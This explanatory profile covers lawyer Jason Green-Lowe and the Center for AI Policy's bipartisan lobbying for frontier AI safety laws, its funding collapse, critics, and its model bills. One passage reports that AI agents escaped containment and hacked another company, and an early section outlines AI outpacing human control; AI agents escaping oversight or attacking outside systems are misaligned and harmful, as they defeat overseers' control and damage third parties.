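# Jason Green-Lowe on winning Republican and Democratic support for AI safety

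## Who Jason Green-Lowe is and what the Center for AI Policy did

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington. Between 2023 and 2025, CAIP lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its main concern was catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of civilization. Green-Lowe believed such rules could attract both Republicans and Democrats if advocates described them in terms that neither party associated with the other. CAIP was separate from the Center for AI Safety, which also lobbied Congress.

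### Green-Lowe's career

Green-Lowe studied political science at Yale and graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010. He then worked for small law firms, representing plaintiffs with claims over injuries, dismissals and evictions. Some of these were product safety cases. As a compliance counselor, he helped homeless shelters follow the federal rules attached to their funding, and for five years he ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. The Center for AI Policy said in its staff profile *Jason Green-Lowe* that he had more than a decade of experience in litigation and compliance. He also did some data science, including building models to predict housing prices and election results.

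He learned from litigation how many loopholes lie between a law and its enforcement, and from compliance work how much of a burden red tape is for the people who have to deal with it. He tried to write CAIP's model bill, later called the Responsible AI Act, with both lessons in mind. None of the jobs he listed before CAIP were on Capitol Hill, and he had never formally led an organization.

Green-Lowe has also said that he has been a rationalist and effective altruist for 15 years. Rationalists are a loose, largely online community interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. The two groups overlap, and most of the large funders that CAIP later approached came from them.

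### A lobby for AI safety

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. That August, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) described the group's aim as building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. CAIP had already proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms. Thomas Larsen was its chief executive. Green-Lowe, its legislative director, was responsible for drafting CAIP's bill and reviewing bills written by others.

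CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Larsen left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe took over as executive director while keeping his legislative duties, and until October 2024 he also wrote all the fundraising applications. CAIP's staff did not reach its maximum of ten people until January 2025, and it averaged about six over the organization's active life.

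The later hires knew Congress much better than the founders had, and came from both parties' offices. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida. Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, on technology policy. Marc Ross, who ran communications, had advised Republican John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign.

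CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organization, a US tax category for nonprofits that may make lobbying their main activity, whereas an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), may do only a limited amount. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes, and many foundations find such groups awkward to fund. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 percent of CAIP's work would have been suitable for a charity.

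The group registered its first lobbyists in late 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists Jakub Kraus, an early staff member, as one of the group's lobbyists, and the AI Labeling Act of 2023, sponsored by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, among the bills it lobbied on. Brendan Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Critics in Bordelon's report called the whole effort a diversion, arguing that talk of apocalypse raised barriers against smaller AI firms and drew attention from more immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination.

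Bordelon also pointed to the two groups' funding, including grants from Lightspeed Grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backed. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged seed funding through an organization that Tallinn sponsored, and said most of its money came from individual donors, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It did not disclose the donors' names. It refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware, but this rule allowed donations from individuals with AI investments. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company.

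CAIP's staff routinely met congressional aides, usually for half an hour. They saw most of the aides who handled AI about once a quarter. They also held expert panels on subjects the aides already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education, to meet people who had never heard of the group. Green-Lowe was startled by how many aides had never come across the idea that AI could endanger public safety on a large scale.

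Three dangers worried CAIP most:

- **Bioweapons.** AI could help someone design or produce a deadly biological agent; Green-Lowe's example was a terrorist who has AI generate a dangerous protein sequence and then orders the material by mail.
- **Intelligence explosions.** AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, so that their abilities grow faster than people can understand or control.
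- **Gradual disempowerment.** People could hand over work and decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer steer their own economy or government.

Green-Lowe conceded that some explosions would be too fast for any government to stop, and that some disempowerment would be slow enough for ordinary legislation. CAIP wanted emergency powers for the cases in between, where a system or a reckless developer would need days or weeks to do damage. He also said most AI models add little to any of the three dangers, so CAIP wanted rules for only the most advanced systems and chips.

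### Why Congress, and why both parties

CAIP could have worked on company pledges, state laws or the White House. Green-Lowe thought pledges were too weak because one company that refused to join could still release a dangerous system. He also said OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, then broken the promise without financial penalty. State laws had more force, but the federal government could override them, and tech companies far outspent the states. By his figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had a budget of $20 million.

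A president can undo a predecessor's executive order in a day. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, and Green-Lowe wanted rules that would still be in force when the most dangerous systems arrived. Many lobbyists were already working on AI by the time Biden signed his order. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that the finance, healthcare and telecommunications industries were lobbying on it alongside technology companies.

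Durable laws are also hard to pass. From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so no AI safety bill could advance without them. But they could not pass most bills alone, because a minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, known as a filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome one. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the legal research institute LawAI put the number of Democratic senators that Republicans needed at seven. LawAI was discussing a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a safety bill. The main way around the filibuster, budget reconciliation, needs only a simple majority but is for taxes and spending. Because CAIP had chosen to work through Congress, it needed support from both parties.

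CAIP did not expect to win them over soon. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed unusually few laws of any kind, and Green-Lowe thought a strong AI law would probably have to wait for a mass movement or a "warning shot", a disaster serious enough to change minds but small enough for government to survive. His precedents were the September 11 attacks, which led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. In the meantime, CAIP's job was to have a bill ready and to be on good terms with the people who would need it. He believed advocates had wasted one such opening in the spring of 2023, when prominent warnings about AI alarmed Congress and nobody had a concrete proposal to offer. Until a crisis comes, it can be hard for donors to tell whether a group is carrying out this plan well.

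### How the money ran out

Fundraising was easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. He sized the team accordingly, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025.

CAIP's minimum budget was about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, with more than 90% of it for staff. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink the group. Its two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. CAIP had earlier tried to do without other staff, such as organizers who could bring in members of the public. Congressional offices then asked whom the group represented, and it lost credibility because it had no good answer.

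Eight funders turned CAIP down, including Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety work. In May 2025, when CAIP had about $150,000 left, Green-Lowe published an appeal for donations and warned that CAIP would have to close within 30 days. The appeal became the first of seven posts in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series in which he argued that AI safety funders spend far too much on research and far too little on political advocacy.

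Almost everything on record about the funders' reasons comes from Green-Lowe, though he published some of their letters in full. At first he reported only general replies: funders saw other projects as more promising, no longer thought politics was an effective route, or had heard advice against CAIP from third parties. Longview praised CAIP's work but said its donors couldn't pay for all the promising AI policy projects it had. Open Philanthropy thought well of CAIP's policy ideas but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first believed, but still too weak to meet its high bar for 501(c)(4) groups.

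A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund objected to a central part of Green-Lowe's political strategy. The manager thought CAIP blurred the difference between AI that is merely unreliable and AI that deceives people and wipes them out, and feared it would give up a clear and honest message in exchange for influence. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP firmly opposed doing so and cited three recent articles in which it had openly stated its fear of human extinction. By Green-Lowe's account, the manager did not respond directly to the articles.

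Green-Lowe's broader complaint was that the funders had no written criteria, so CAIP never knew how many meetings or amended bills would have been enough. This seems fair as applied to Longview, whose letter contained no criticism, and Macroscopic Ventures, which gave no reason. It is less convincing against Open Philanthropy, which gave no scores but did cite political skill and lobbying results, both of which are relevant to judging a lobbying group.

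In his forum comments, Green-Lowe agreed with a reader who suspected that CAIP had lost its funding because Larsen left, though no funder has said so publicly. He added that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons". Elsewhere in the same discussion, he said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed before the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Those reasons are not especially private, and a donor could reasonably have given them some weight.

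Readers of the appeal also had doubts. One warned of adverse selection, since an outsider who funds a group that every well-informed funder has passed on is probably missing something. Another found CAIP's achievements hard to verify and thought it odd that CAIP would ask for $1.6 million after so little contact with the community. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP should perhaps have posted sooner, but pointed to its weekly newsletter, its public events and a 15-page estimate of its impact that he had sent the same reader a year earlier. A third reader worried that CAIP might close anyway and the gift would be wasted, but gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight.

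Others offered kinder explanations for the funders' silence. A government relations professional who had met Green-Lowe suspected that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their billionaire backers had made donors nervous. Someone else, who admitted to guessing, suggested that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would be slow to support a group that wanted to restrain those companies.

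### Since June 2025

The appeal did not raise enough, and as of June 2025 the Center for AI Policy had stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month with at least six months' funding in hand, or roughly $900,000. It kept its legal status and a small reserve, which paid for its two remaining activities: free, confidential advice on draft legislation and a student network. In that network, described in the center's *Policy Advocacy Network*, university AI safety groups build interactive demonstrations of what advanced AI can do and present them to policymakers.

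Green-Lowe said that he would return full-time if funding became available. He has since taken a job at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. MATS lists him in its profile *Jason Green-Lowe* as a senior research manager who particularly enjoys helping its scholars make their policy and governance research more useful. The job is unexpected because he had just written seven essays against funding so much research, though his complaint was that most of it never reached anyone who could act on it.

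## His case for advocacy that both parties can accept

One objection to moving money from research to lobbying is that lobbying can backfire. Green-Lowe addressed this in a May 2025 essay from the same series. By his count, three people were researching US AI governance for every one advocating for it. He argued that research could explain why companies are tempted to release risky systems too early, but changing their incentives would take political pressure.

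Some advocates do harm by being rude. Green-Lowe conceded that someone who tells congressional aides that only an idiot would support AI development, or who keeps interrupting them, might do better to stay at home. He thought almost anyone could avoid such rudeness by staying calm, asking questions and listening to the answers.

He took the danger of partisanship more seriously. If an advocate's arguments or manner seem to belong to one party, people may link AI safety with that party, and the other may reject it for that reason alone. He thought the risk was greatest for people from places like Berkeley, California, where he said 90% voted for Kamala Harris, because they may not notice how much their vocabulary differs from the average American's. But he saw this as a habit that training could fix, so he didn't think it was a reason for advocates to stay silent.

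His rules were practical:

- Give each advocate training, which in his experience takes about four hours per person.
- Don't compare AI to global warming or COVID while at work.
- Insist that any bill you endorse has co-sponsors from both parties.
- Before signing an open letter, check that it doesn't insult either party.
- Keep an eye on the partisan balance of your staff, and hire from whichever party is short. Colleagues from that party can then say whether a draft sounds neutral.

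He advised people to stay out of public advocacy if they know they are too partisan to follow such rules. The four-hour figure is his own impression, and he didn't say how he arrived at it.

Green-Lowe also wanted advocates to look up a legislator's voting record before a meeting and try to connect an AI safety bill to one of that legislator's pet issues. He gave two Republican senators as examples. Chuck Grassley "loves whistleblowers", so an advocate could bring him a bill to protect people who report dangers inside AI companies. Josh Hawley distrusts Big Tech, so he might like mandatory audits. This approach gives legislators a reason to support a bill, in addition to the neutral language that removes a reason to oppose it. CAIP's arguments about national security, China and child safety also gave legislators reasons for support.

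### CAIP's approach to Republicans

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) followed the hiring rule. It had Marc Ross and Brian Waldrip from Republican politics and Kate Forscey from Democratic politics, so its staff could check a draft for either party. Ross had worked on several Republican presidential campaigns, and Waldrip had been on the staff of the House transportation committee, according to CAIP's staff profiles *Marc Ross* and *Brian Waldrip*.

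In late August 2024, Waldrip and a colleague visited South Dakota, a state with two Republican senators. The colleague wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *What South Dakota Thinks About AI* that they met political representatives, academics and other residents, and co-hosted a discussion at Dakota State University. People were excited about AI in farming, education and health care. Many feared overregulation, and one representative said, "We don't want to get in the way." People also worried about autonomous weapons, future frontier models, scams and apps that could exploit pictures of students. The visitors mostly listened, and the account of their trip didn't call for any particular law.

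Green-Lowe had been harsher on the state's senators that June. In *South Dakotans Have a Unique Opportunity to Call for Safe AI Legislation*, Green-Lowe (2024) complained that an AI "roadmap" from Senator Mike Rounds proposed $32 billion in "Silicon Valley handouts" and included little about safety. He also criticized Senator John Thune's plan to let companies "self-certify" their products as safe. He asked readers to call both men and demand a federal office to oversee general-purpose AI, with civil and criminal liability for bad actors.

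None of this insults Republicans as a party, and plenty of conservatives dislike handouts to Silicon Valley. But Green-Lowe was attacking two senators whose help he needed, in a newspaper their voters read. One of them, Thune, became Senate majority leader the following January.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was more charitable to the Republican platform of July 2024, which promised to replace Biden's AI order with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform didn't define human flourishing, so CAIP's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) suggested two possible sources. One was the Vatican. Catholic scholars had used the phrase as a test of whether people were using AI well, and Pope Francis wanted to open AI's "black box" and have dedicated bodies examine its ethics. The other was James Heckman, a Nobel-winning economist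 at the University of Chicago, who urged policymakers to look beyond financial statistics to health, relationships, freedom and dignity. CAIP said it "wholeheartedly approves" if Republicans had such concerns in mind, because those concerns also pointed toward safer and more transparent AI.

CAIP found common ground cleverly but selectively. The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes the rest of the passage, in which the party called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. CAIP left that out and didn't discuss what the promise of free speech might mean for AI rules.

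CAIP had at least picked a phrase that lasted, "human flourishing". In *AI, Human Flourishing, and the American Common Good*, published on the website of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) used it to argue that lawmakers and developers think too much about efficiency, speed and scale. Thayer was quoting Trump's AI order of January 2025. Under that order, though, the United States is to promote human flourishing by securing its "global AI dominance", which isn't obviously a reason for safety rules.

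Two days after Trump's election, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024), a memo in which it predicted minimal federal oversight and a focus on competition with China. CAIP warned against a "careless or hasty" repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, though it acknowledged that the order could be better. It also made an argument that might appeal to business, which was that if Washington did nothing, states and foreign governments would write a patchwork of rules, and complying with them all could cost companies more. CAIP described most of Trump's allies in technology as opponents of regulation, with Elon Musk as the main exception.

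A month later, Trump named one of those allies, the entrepreneur David Sacks, as his "AI and crypto czar". In a statement from the Center for AI Policy (2024), Green-Lowe called Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" and said the group was "excited to see what he can do". Given what CAIP had written in November, this praise was probably meant more to gain access than to assess Sacks's views. CAIP similarly welcomed two more Trump appointees in its *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024).

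### SB 1047 and the party platforms

CAIP's campaign for California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with Green-Lowe's rules. The bill would have required companies that spend over $100 million training a model to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut the model down. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

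In September 2024, CAIP organized a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to sign SB 1047. *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) lists the partners as Public Citizen, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the Incarcerated Nation Network and Accountable Tech. None of them was a conservative group.

The bill's sponsors did claim a "broad bipartisan coalition". The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes their press release, which lists 77% of California voters along with AI researchers, unions, Hollywood artists and the National Organization for Women. Many Republicans were probably among the 77%, and Musk had endorsed the bill. But a suspicious Republican aide would have recognized several of the organizations as allied with the Democrats.

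The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also harshly criticized Newsom. Five days before his decision, CAIP said in *There's No Middle Ground for Gov. Newsom on AI Safety* (2024) that a veto would show that he "cares more about his Big Tech donors" than about public safety. He vetoed the bill, and in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), CAIP accused him of endangering the public. Neither statement mentions a Republican legislator who supported the bill.

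In Green-Lowe's defense, the bill could pass without Republican votes because Democrats had large majorities in California's legislature. He also did not publish his rule about co-sponsors until eight months later, and the campaign showed that CAIP was willing to attack a prominent Democrat. Still, a group that lobbies Congress and campaigns for a Democrat's bill in California runs some risk of the association he warned about.

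By contrast, in August 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) praised the Democratic platform for covering the key themes of AI safety but criticized its reliance on voluntary guidelines. It pointed out that nobody depends on voluntary guidelines to fight wildfires or keep airplanes in the air. It named four Democratic senators who had acknowledged the need for mandatory outside evaluations and urged other Democrats to join them.

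So the party that had written seven paragraphs on AI got the tougher review, while the party that had promised to repeal the Biden order got encouragement for two words. This approach makes sense for a lobbyist who already has one party's attention and wants the other's, but it is less helpful to a voter who wants to know which party's plans are safer.

### Whether the Biden order alienated Republicans

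Most of Green-Lowe's rules concern what advocates say and whom they hire. One reader of his essay argued that AI safety became a party issue for a different reason. In this reader's account, advocates in 2023 had no trouble suppressing their partisan instincts. They took technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and it acted on some of them. The reader thought this alone had created lasting Republican opposition to something that had been fairly neutral. If the reader is right, four hours of training would not have prevented that opposition.

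Some conservatives described the backlash in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the Republican platform an "unsurprising" response to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, by decree.

Dean Ball put more of the blame on how much the administration had tried to do at once. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written after the 2024 election, he complained that the administration had mixed technical safety with bias, the environment and social equity. He thought this had turned many Republicans against AI safety, to the point that some wanted to disband the government's AI Safety Institute. But he also believed Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take the largest risks seriously, provided safety advocates could form narrow alliances with them.

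The Biden connection was still in the news in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traced ties between people who worked on Biden's AI policy and a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

Green-Lowe replied that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan, and that the people who pushed for this one had ignored his advice to get sponsors from both parties. He also thought they had gained little, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. Stopping that would have taken further laws, which the order made harder to pass. He wrote that when legislators say no, advocates have to honor the decision, because going around them will "quickly and predictably backfire".

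The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had taken a middle position on federal reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. In October 2024 it supported the requirements but urged Congress to authorize them explicitly, according to the publication list in its *CAIP work*.

The reader still thought the order had been worth having, because it drew attention to safety testing and a company that must report bad results has a strong incentive to avoid them. People who expected nothing from Congress and thought time was short had good reason to try the White House. Another reader doubted that Republican opposition would last, and pointed out that some congressional Republicans had taken up protection for AI whistleblowers that week. Green-Lowe tended to agree, and said the Republican staffers he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk.

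His criticism of the order is persuasive, but it weakens his advice about vocabulary. If a policy can pick up a party label just because one party adopts it, avoiding that label depends much less on word choice than on the rule about co-sponsors. That rule also has a serious drawback, because it lets either party delay action for as long as it likes.

Green-Lowe thought time was short. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working rules until October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, the rules could take until 2030, and he feared that superintelligence would arrive sooner. By the end of the exchange he had settled on the more modest claim that bipartisan advocacy is harmless, so fear of a backlash does not justify avoiding it.

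### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, was worried about campaigns that prompt their opponents to organize. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, he argued that advocates had once been able to present safety policy as common sense, prudent if the risks were real and harmless if they weren't. A conservative politician could support it with little political risk. The fight over SB 1047 then brought companies, open-source advocates and skeptical academics together in a public coalition that would be ready to oppose the next bill. Leicht thought this would have happened even if Newsom had signed, but the veto left advocates with a polarized debate and no law.

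The defeat also gave politicians elsewhere an excuse to conclude that the case for safety rules was weak, since California wouldn't pass a bill that its own supporters called minimal.

Green-Lowe quoted this last point and conceded it, but saw no good alternative to trying. If advocates had warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, people would have questioned their sincerity. If they had kept quiet, people would have asked why they had hidden the danger.

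Green-Lowe also did not think AI safety advocates could have caught the industry unprepared. He argued that a serious bill makes existing opponents visible. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs even if nobody had lobbied for AI safety. A bill takes months to become law, and a public relations firm can prepare a campaign against it in a couple of weeks.

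He is probably right about the companies. The argument works less well for academics and open-source developers, who don't keep teams of lobbyists in Washington and might have tolerated a different bill. Leicht said explicitly that he was not condemning the strategy behind SB 1047, so the two men disagreed less than Green-Lowe suggests in his reply.

Events in California have since partly supported each of them. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, and Wiener thanked him for his partnership (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The damage was less lasting than Leicht had feared.

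But Mission Local reported that Wiener had compromised by leaving out shutdown requirements and mandatory third-party audits. The new law failed to trigger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked another company. Wiener and some safety experts now say that blocking the original bill was a mistake.

Leicht's more serious challenge to Green-Lowe came in early 2025. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that in 2023 an advocate could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about Big Tech, because few politicians had made up their minds about AI. Two years later, he argues, many associated AI safety with Biden-era regulation, so a Republican who heard a new argument for an old proposal would ask whether Democrats had wanted the same thing the year before.

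Leicht imagined a "head of AI security" visiting Congress who closely resembles last year's head of AI safety. He thought such rebranding could help only after advocates changed what they were asking for. He wrote that bipartisan support "has to be bought". Congress quietly passes some bills with votes from both parties, but these tend to be cheap. If a policy is costly, one side has an incentive to turn it into a public fight.

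Green-Lowe's rules don't really answer this objection. He tells advocates to find the legislator who will like an existing policy, without changing the policy. He was willing to weaken rules if a company credibly threatened to move its laboratories abroad, but that is a concession to industry, and Leicht asked what advocates would give up for Republicans. Green-Lowe's examples suggest a partial answer. Whistleblower protection costs companies little and already appeals to Grassley, so it could pass Leicht's test. Mandatory audits are harder to win support for, even though Hawley distrusts Big Tech.

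The two men also disagreed about mass movements. Green-Lowe wanted to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group, including the protest group Pause AI. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, feared that politicians would stop believing in public concern about AI if they learned that safety funders had organized it. He preferred small groups that speak for a particular constituency. His model was the youth organization Encode, which was also on Green-Lowe's list.

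### Miller's appeal to conservative values

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, had little interest in neutral language. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staffers. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) observed that most AI safety advocates leaned left and were neglecting possible allies on the right, even though Republicans were in power.

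Miller told the audience that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He kept his discussion of human extinction short, because many people seem unconcerned by it, and spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and machines would take every job, leaving husbands unable to support their families and mothers dependent on welfare. He also predicted that artificial girlfriends and boyfriends would put young people off marriage, and that the AI industry would worship its creation as a "sand-god". He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called for a halt to all development of superintelligence and for public shaming of anyone who tried to build it.

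The case for this approach is that people act on what they already value, so a speech without partisan content may fail to persuade a partisan audience. Miller reported good questions afterwards and follow-up from conservative media, including an interview with Steve Bannon's *War Room*. This is his own account, and media interest does not necessarily lead to votes in Congress.

Kaj Sotala, who commented on the talk, liked the idea of appealing to conservative values but thought Miller had gone well beyond that. Miller said he didn't want AI to be a partisan issue, yet he blamed it on liberals and called its developers "our political enemies". Sotala feared that liberals who heard this might support AI because conservatives hated it. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots were doing to relationships.

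Miller answered that he would make a different case to liberals, perhaps about the gap between AI trillionaires and the unemployed. This is close to Green-Lowe's advice on Grassley and Hawley. But an advocate can talk to Grassley about whistleblowers without offending a Democrat who hears of it, whereas Miller published his speech online, where anyone could read his attack on the left. He also included rationalists, Green-Lowe's own community, among the people who had made superintelligence their god.

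## The bill and the arguments offered to Republicans

CAIP published its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in the spring of 2024, while Biden was president. In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, it replaced that bill with the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe called the newer version "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

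Neither version would have stopped AI development. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when CAIP mentioned a ban or a pause, congressional aides stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. When CAIP talked about mandatory audits, the aides invited it back to meet more senior staff. Green-Lowe concluded that audits were about as much as Congress would listen to.

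### The 2024 bill and its critics

The 2024 bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section. The lowest tier would initially cover systems trained with less than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, and their developers would have no new duties. Developers in the next tier would have to register their training plans and test their systems every month. If a system scored 80% on certain benchmarks, they would have to stop training and report it.

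The system would then count as "high-concern", and its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Panels of three officials would score each application, normally within 60 days, and could consider the applicant's reputation. Anyone who went ahead with training after the agency refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison.

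The blogger thought the bill was serious and well drafted, but worried about giving officials so much discretion, which they might use to keep out newcomers or deny Elon Musk a permit.

Libertarians objected to much more than that. thezvi quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calling the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson said it was the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Chilson is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to Reason's *Neil Chilson*.

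Chilson made his full case in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, writing that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons and could halt research on a model that proved too competent. Open-source projects would have to track their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Buying or giving away even one covered chip without the right form would be a crime. The head of the agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without anyone's approval, and after a presidential declaration could seize and destroy hardware. Fines and fees would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to impose them.

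Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called this "deeply misleading". He replied that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models, charged open-source projects no application fees and required regulators to treat them fairly. The emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

Green-Lowe and Chilson both overstated their case on weather forecasting. According to the blogger, the bill listed forecasting among the uses that qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not an exemption. Green-Lowe didn't really answer the charge about open source, since a project can pay no fees and still have to track its users. His answer on emergency powers was better, because he named a specific limit that Chilson had left out.

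Chilson also said the bill tried to exempt the agency from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new regulations. The blogger read the clause as letting the agency skip the usual waiting period in urgent cases, with Congress still able to reject the rule afterwards. Under another clause, if Congress rejected a rule, the agency could change one threshold or consequence by 20% and treat the result as a new rule. The blogger, who wanted most of the bill to pass, thought Chilson had a strong point about this clause and would have deleted it. Green-Lowe's short letter didn't mention that clause, the chip forms or the fines.

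### How the 2025 bill would work

The revised bill applied only to the largest general-purpose systems. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said when it released the text that the bill would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who built narrow AI for limited uses. The spending threshold was ten times that of California's SB 1047.

A developer above the threshold would go through these steps:

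1. It hires an independent auditor, who examines whether its safeguards are strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.
2. If they are, the auditor certifies this.
3. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand further safeguards.
4. When the office is satisfied, it issues a permit and the developer can deploy the system.

Some companies already let outsiders test their models, but Green-Lowe thought these evaluators had too little bargaining power. The company could rush them or give them an early version of the model, and it didn't have to let them in at all. If the law required an audit and the government could block a release over a poor one, the auditor could safely be frank. The office would need enough technical staff to recognize a poor audit, so the bill gave it special hiring powers.

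A permit would not protect a company from lawsuits. Developers, makers of add-ons and users who together caused a catastrophe would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could recover the whole sum from any one of them, including a rich developer whose partners had no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, while private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe's reason for adding liability was that a company will always know things about its own system that a regulator doesn't.

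The bill also kept emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties. In one of his better arguments for conservatives, Green-Lowe said that writing the rules in advance would restrain the government as well as prepare it. Without them, officials might hesitate for too long, or panic and nationalize the whole industry over a marginal threat.

### How Republican-friendly it was

Some of the changes addressed libertarian complaints. The exemption for narrow AI settled the argument about weather models. Green-Lowe described a reporting rule for wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, which would replace a form for every covered chip transferred. Private auditors would do work that the earlier bill gave to government panels.

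The outline of the bill changed little between 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) listed its key policies as permitting, hardware monitoring, liability reform, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) gave the same list, except that the first item became "permitting based on independent private audits".

The private audit therefore comes before the government's decision and doesn't replace it. Republicans who worried that civil servants would be slow or incompetent had some reason to prefer the new version, but those who thought nobody should need federal permission to release software had almost none. The new agency was also a problem for people without that objection. A political professional who read the 2024 bill at the blogger's request called it "a very good v1" but thought it was a serious mistake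 not to use an existing agency. A bipartisan draft in Congress in 2026 relied more on the private sector than CAIP's proposal had, with audits but no agency veto, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

It is therefore fair to call the 2025 bill "more Republican-friendly" than the 2024 bill, but it was still a licensing system. On its page *Model Legislation*, the Center for AI Policy called the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress and said it was close to the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". The Center offered to help any office that wanted only part of the bill, and didn't mind who got the credit.

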